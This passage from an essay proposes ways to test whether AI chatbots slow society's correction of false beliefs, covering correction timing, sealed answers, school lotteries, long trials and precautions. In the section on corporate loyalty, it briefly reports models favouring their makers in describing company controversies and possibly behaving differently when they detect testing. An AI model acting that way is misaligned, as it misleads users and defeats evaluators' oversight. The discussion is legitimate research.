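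Reassuring results need the same treatment. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found what its title says, and *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) found in an experiment that the beliefs of people with access to a chatbot became more accurate. These findings are only weak evidence against the danger, because chatbots could be right about nearly everything and still share one important error. If such a finding had a 95% chance of appearing in a harmless world and an 80% chance in a dangerous one, it would lower the 10% to about 9%.

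### What to look for at each stage

The four stages of error correction can fail separately, so it makes sense to look for evidence about each.

| Stage | Would support the danger | Would count against it | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Heavy users of AI catch fewer planted errors on their own than other people do, and the gap grows over the years | They catch as many or more | Heavy users were less careful to begin with, or the planted errors were too easy |
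| Spreading | Chatbots go on repeating a refuted claim after journals and newspapers have dropped it | Chatbots change their answers before textbooks do | The refutation was obscure, or the chatbot could not search the web |
| Accepting | Given the same good evidence, heavy users change their minds less than other people | They change their minds as much or more | They had already heard the evidence, or they distrust whoever presented it |
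| Acting | Agencies take longer to drop a policy after their own experts accept that it failed | They take less time, or courts overturn more bad automated decisions | A change of government, a shortage of money, or a flood of weak complaints |

Researchers can deal with many of the explanations in the last column by choosing a good comparison. For instance, if they choose at random who uses AI heavily, the heavy users will not, on average, have started out less careful than the others. The last row is the hardest because nobody can randomly assign governments to use AI.

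These observations would show whether the things that used to end false consensuses are getting weaker, which is probably the most anyone can learn in less than a lifetime. None of them would show that a false consensus was permanent.

### How long a refutation takes to arrive

The simplest test is to measure how long corrections take. Researchers would start with claims refuted on a known date, such as the findings of retracted papers or medical advice that health authorities reversed. For each claim, they would record when newspapers, encyclopedias, textbooks and chatbots stopped repeating it. They could then compare correction times for claims refuted before and after chatbots became common.

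Famous refutations spread fastest, so the researchers should choose claims systematically, for example by taking every retraction from a certain month, rather than using the ones they happen to remember. They also have to keep the claims that nobody has corrected yet. Leaving those out would make correction look faster than it is, because the sample would miss claims that take longer to correct.

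Part of this test already exists. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers and asked whether each paper had been retracted. The models wrongly said no in 82% to 88% of cases. When they correctly said yes, the reasons they gave were often wrong.

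When the models saw the title and abstract, they made only 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound papers. But a model that nearly always answers "not retracted" gives its user little information. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a paper has been retracted, and gets that answer from the best of the three models, should lower the estimate only to about 8%.

This result is worrying for models working from memory, but it is only weak evidence about chatbots in general, since many can search the web. A model may also fail to identify a retracted paper and still answer correctly about its subject. A better test is to ask models every month what an ordinary user would ask, such as whether a certain drug works. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a small model confidently repeating a claim without accounting for later corrections.

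Speed can't be the only measure. A chatbot that dropped a claim whenever anyone challenged it would get a perfect score, but it would also have dropped the link between smoking and cancer when tobacco companies disputed it. So the list of claims also needs some false refutations, which a good system should reject.

AI companies could help by keeping public records of what they changed and when. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* proposes public logs of significant model updates and of outputs that companies have withdrawn as false. At present, outsiders who see an answer change usually can't tell whether the company corrected an error or introduced one.

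### Sealed answers

Because a chatbot may repeat an accepted answer it has seen, as Claude Code sometimes did, researchers need questions whose answers only a small group knows so far. These could draw on census results that statistics offices finish months before publishing, company drug trials whose results stay locked until a set date, and secret files that national archives open after a fixed number of years.

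Before the answer comes out, the researchers would ask people who use AI a lot, people who hardly use it, and several chatbots what they think the answer is and how sure they are. Whoever holds the answer would publish a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that anyone can recompute later to check that nobody altered the text. After publication, the researchers would ask the same people again within a week, after a year, and after five years.

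Suppose people think that 20,000 civilians died in a war, and files show that 50,000 did. If the average estimate a year later is 44,000, people have closed 80% of the gap. If those who rely on AI have closed only 50% of it, and researchers randomly assigned them to do so, AI is probably slowing correction. It would be even more worrying if the chatbots and their users had all been wrong in the same direction to begin with.

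Researchers could do this with news as well, if they recruited people as quickly as Costello and colleagues did after the attempt on Trump.

Existing audits of chatbots come close to this test, but they measure how often chatbots are wrong, and the test depends on how long they stay wrong. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a study that measured how accurately six commercial chatbots answered questions about current news. In another study, by Forum AI, researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That error rate is high, but a chatbot that makes many errors and corrects them within days may do less lasting damage than one that makes a single error and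 never corrects it.

Sealed answers are useful only if somebody is willing to unseal them, and a government that wants to protect a falsehood will not be. For such cases, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests building an artificial social network of AI agents, having some of them try to delete the evidence of a historical event, and seeing whether the others notice and repair the record. The experimenters would know the truth because they had invented the event. However, simulated people don't get angry about missing relatives, as the Katyn families did, so the experiment might underestimate a real society's ability to correct the record.

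### Letting schools start at different times

A government could introduce AI tutors in stages, as China did with its textbooks, and choose the order by lottery. If 300 schools wanted the tutor, 100 would get it in the first year, another 100 in the second and the rest in the third. Pupils who left one of the last schools in the second year would never have had it. Researchers could follow them for the rest of their lives and compare them with pupils of the same age who did.

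Etchie and Taiwo (2026), in *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School*, propose something close to this. They would introduce an AI learning system either by lottery or in waves, and follow pupils from middle school through high school and beyond. The system would record everything the AI told pupils so that outsiders could check it. The study, which they have not yet run, is designed to test whether children learn more. To test error correction, researchers would have to add other tasks. For example, they could give pupils a confidently written text with a mistake in it, or tell them that something they learned last year has turned out to be wrong, and see how the pupils respond.

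Such a study needs many schools, because pupils in the same school resemble one another. The formula for the AI judges applies here too. With 100 schools of 100 pupils each and a correlation of 0.1 between schoolmates, each school gives as much information as 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 9.2, independent pupils, so all 10,000 pupils give as much as about 920 independent ones.

Estonia shows how easily a country can lose the chance to compare schools that have AI tools with schools that don't. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* set out a plan to give AI tools to pupils in grades 10 and 11 from September 2025, and to vocational schools and new tenth-graders a year later. But the voluntary programme, AI Leap, covered 99% of upper secondary schools in its first year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee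 hears how Estonian schools use AI app*, so there are almost no schools left to compare them with. Eesti Elu also reported that rules on children's data delayed the tools for students, so the plan's dates aren't a reliable guide to who had access.

Researchers could still compare Estonians who just missed the programme with those a year younger, but many in the older group will have used ChatGPT at home. In a survey of 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries, 79% had used AI for homework or assignments, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report. Primary schools offer a better opportunity, because Estonia is waiting for an impact study before it brings AI to them.

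Researchers should compare everyone in the schools that had the tutor with everyone in the schools that didn't, whether or not they used it. Comparing pupils who use AI with pupils in the same school who don't would be a mistake, because pupils who are struggling may ask for more help. The Korean summary mentions that students who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science on the PISA tests, and that the OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher, warned against reading this as cause and effect. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) makes the related point that researchers running small experiments usually dictate how students use AI, while in real life students decide for themselves.

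Someone other than the supplier also has to do the measuring. In the Korean summary of its report, OpenAI says that use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advises governments to require independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse. This is good advice, and more credible for coming from a supplier. Estonia has already had the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics assess the risks of its programme. One of the twelve risks on the centre's list, which AI Leap has published, is "value drift", the possibility that an app controlled by a foreign company will pass on values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. To find out whether that has happened, someone has to ask pupils about their values before and after they use the app.

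### Years with a chatbot, and years without

The most direct test would be to give some people a chatbot, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups' beliefs years later. Most trials so far have been much shorter. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a three-week trial with a follow-up four weeks later. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 adults.

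The length of a study's follow-up matters because the results can change over time. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared ways of correcting common misconceptions. After ten days, an AI dialogue about the misconception had worked clearly better than reading a textbook, but after two months the gap had narrowed.

The most useful trial now under way is probably in Benin. Eke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, registered an experiment with about 3,000 students at two public universities. A third got a general chatbot on WhatsApp, paid for by the researchers, a third got the same chatbot and a second one that checks facts, and the rest got neither. Access ran from 2 April to 15 May 2026, around the presidential election of 12 April. The researchers are measuring what students know and believe about politics, whom they trust and how they vote.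 The project is due to end in June 2027.

Benin is a good place to study this because only about a third of the population uses the internet, so a chatbot changes more there than in a country where everyone can already search. The group with the fact-checker is also valuable because it shows what happens when people can easily consult a second source. Six weeks is a short time, but someone could go back to the same students in 2031 and find out which of them still believed something false from the campaign.

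People drop out of long studies. If 15% left each year, only 44% would remain after five years, and those who stayed might be unusual. Official records reduce this problem, though none exist for beliefs. *Access to Information, News Consumption and Democratic Participation*, a French trial that gives young adults nine months of free access to a national newspaper, uses state voting records, so it can measure turnout even among people who stop answering surveys.

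People in the comparison group will also start using chatbots. If 90% of the treatment group and 60% of the comparison group eventually use them, the difference between the groups will be only 30% of the effect on a person who uses one. To detect a difference that small, a trial would need about eleven times as many people as one in which everyone in the treatment group and no one in the comparison group used chatbots (1/0.3² ≈ 11).

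It may therefore be easier to pay people to stop using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About half were assigned to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the others for one day, with software blocking more than thirty assistants. Everyone had agreed to do without AI for $40 a week. At that price, keeping 500 people off AI for a year would cost about $1 million, which is cheap by the standards of medical trials.

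Participants who stopped using AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot. This is relevant because people with doubts might discuss them with those same friends, relatives or colleagues. But the study didn't test what anyone believed. People who agree to give up AI for $40 a week may also depend on it less than most, and only 442 of the 625 answered the follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment ended.

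Communities that already do without AI, for religious reasons or because they have poor internet connections, could serve as a longer-term comparison. They differ from their neighbours in so many other ways that the results would be hard to interpret. Still, if such a community noticed a mistake that everyone else had missed, that would be important evidence regardless of the statistics.

A deeper limitation of all these trials is that they give chatbots to a few hundred or a few thousand people while the rest of society, including its newspapers, teachers and sceptical relatives, works as before. The danger is that AI could change those too. To test for that, researchers would have to assign whole towns or schools to use chatbots or go without, and even then the trial would not capture AI's wider effects on science, which a town gets from elsewhere.

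### Asking each company's model about the company

Competing AI systems can correct one another only if they differ on the questions that matter. One place to look for such differences is on topics where a model's owner has something to lose. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discuss their own company's controversies more favourably than those of other companies.

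A fair test of whether a model is biased toward its maker has to allow for the possibility that the maker's scandals really are milder. Suppose a model rates the seriousness of a lawsuit against its maker at 4 out of 10, and similar lawsuits against other companies at 7. Rival companies' models rate the first lawsuit at 6 and the others at 7. Since the rival models' ratings also differ by one point, only two points of the first model's three-point gap look like bias.

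*Corporate Loyalty* acknowledges that its results might depend on which three models it used for each company, and that models might behave differently when they detect that they are being tested through a programming interface rather than the normal chat window. It also suggests that developers train their models to disclose conflicts of interest. A test in *Value Leakage* (2026) would help enforce this, because it records whether a model discloses that its relationship with its developer may have biased an estimate involving that developer.

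Loyalties of this kind differ between models, so users can still compare them. A bias that all the models share is more worrying. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) found several shared biases in an audit with 1.9 billion data points, reported in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. Models tended to favour left-wing politicians over right-wing ones and Western countries over poorer ones, and asking in Chinese or Russian did not remove the preference for the West.

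These are leanings in how models treat names, and a model can lean towards a country without saying anything false about it. A closer test would be to ask models factual questions whose answers governments dispute, such as who fired first in a border clash. The models should come from each of the countries involved and from several others, and the questions should include some that later evidence has settled. If models from rival countries gave the same wrong answer to the settled questions, that would support the third premise much more strongly than any measure of political leaning.

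### Popular measurements that settle little

Surveys of trust are an unreliable sign of how well a society knows things, though people often cite them because they are easy to run and come out every year. Trust can fall because people have caught a source in a lie, which is a form of error correction, and it would presumably be high if a false consensus had succeeded.

Researchers would have to find out whether people trust a chatbot more when it is right, not just how much they trust it overall. Suppose people in two towns ask the same chatbot a hundred questions, it gets 20 wrong, and people in each town trust 80 of the answers. In the first town, the 20 answers they distrust are exactly the wrong ones. In the second, they distrust answers at random, so they accept about 16 of the 20 wrong ones. A survey of how much people trust the chatbot would get the same result in both towns.

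Counts of AI-generated text have a similar fault. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of American news articles. The same paper points out that knowing whether AI or a human wrote something isn't enough to tell whether it is reliable. A count also doesn't measure how many people read the articles or how much an error matters, and one false paragraph in a textbook could matter more than a large number of fake product reviews.

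Diversity loss happens both when people learn the truth and when they get stuck on a false belief, as the gardeners showed. To tell which has happened, someone has to introduce new evidence and see whether opinions change. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outsiders could run such an experiment without an AI company's help, by writing a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some randomly chosen users. The extension could, for example, add a rival explanation to the answers. Months later, the researchers could show everyone in the study evidence for that explanation and see who accepted it.

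If trust, variety and the amount of human reporting all changed sharply in the same year, it would still be worth finding out why. But each of these changes is about as likely in a society that can correct its mistakes as in one that can't, so they shouldn't change anyone's estimate much.

### Acting before the proof

Studies that follow people for years will produce results in the 2030s. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns that the loss of mental skills may take years to show, and that AI changes so fast that a long study may describe systems nobody uses any more. Yang and colleagues argue that it may be critical to act before society's capacity to respond erodes.

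The argument for acting before there is proof is stronger here than in most debates about technology. With an ordinary hazard such as river pollution, some fish die while people wait for proof, but the proof does eventually come. If AI destroyed a society's ability to discover its mistakes, the society could no longer discover that mistake either. Someone who insists on proof first may be asking for evidence that could exist only while the danger was still small. If the harm were permanent, even a 3% chance of it would justify considerable spending to prevent it.

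The obvious precautions restrict what people or AI systems may say, and those restrictions can also damage a society's ability to correct its mistakes. A government that can order chatbots to remove false statements has to decide which statements are false. In 1948, the Soviet government thought it was protecting biology from a harmful doctrine when it suppressed genetics. A law against AI misinformation would also give a future ruler much of what they would need to impose a permanent false consensus. Milder measures have similar problems. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* notes that central moderation is difficult because cultures disagree about what counts as good evidence, and that tools for tracing who made a piece of content could also be used for surveillance.

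So both AI and the precautions against it could cause irreversible harm, and the size of the danger doesn't settle what to do about it. To take an invented example, suppose there is a 3% chance that AI permanently damages error correction. A strict licensing law for chatbots lowers this to 2% but has a 2% chance of turning into permanent censorship, which raises the total risk to about 4%. A public archive that keeps dated copies of books, newspapers and old AI models lowers the 3% only to 2.5%, but it is very unlikely to cause a disaster of its own. The archive is the better precaution even though it reduces the original danger less.

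People who want to act now and people who fear censorship could therefore agree on many measures that add independent checks, since these are safer than stopping anyone from speaking. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* proposes "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that libraries, universities and museums would maintain. Many collections in different countries would be better than a single official one, which would bring back the problem of who decides. Governments could also require AI companies to give outside researchers access for audits.

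Warning people about AI persuasion doesn't silence anyone either. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before talking to a chatbot that would try to change their views, and found that the warning helped them resist. A warning may also make people resist a chatbot that is right, which would be harmful if AI is mostly accurate. The study also measured people's general trust in AI, and anyone who wants to use such warnings widely should do the same.

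Introducing AI in schools by lottery is both a precaution and an experiment, but it makes some children wait two years for a tutor that may turn out to be excellent. A country that restricts AI could make the law expire after a few years unless parliament renews it, which would force somebody to ask whether the law had worked.

This advice assumes a government that wants its people to find out the truth. A government that doesn't will ignore the advice or adopt only the parts that help with surveillance. In that case, the precautions that matter are those outsiders can take, such as keeping copies of the country's newspapers and archives abroad and ensuring that at least some chatbots available to its people are trained on them.
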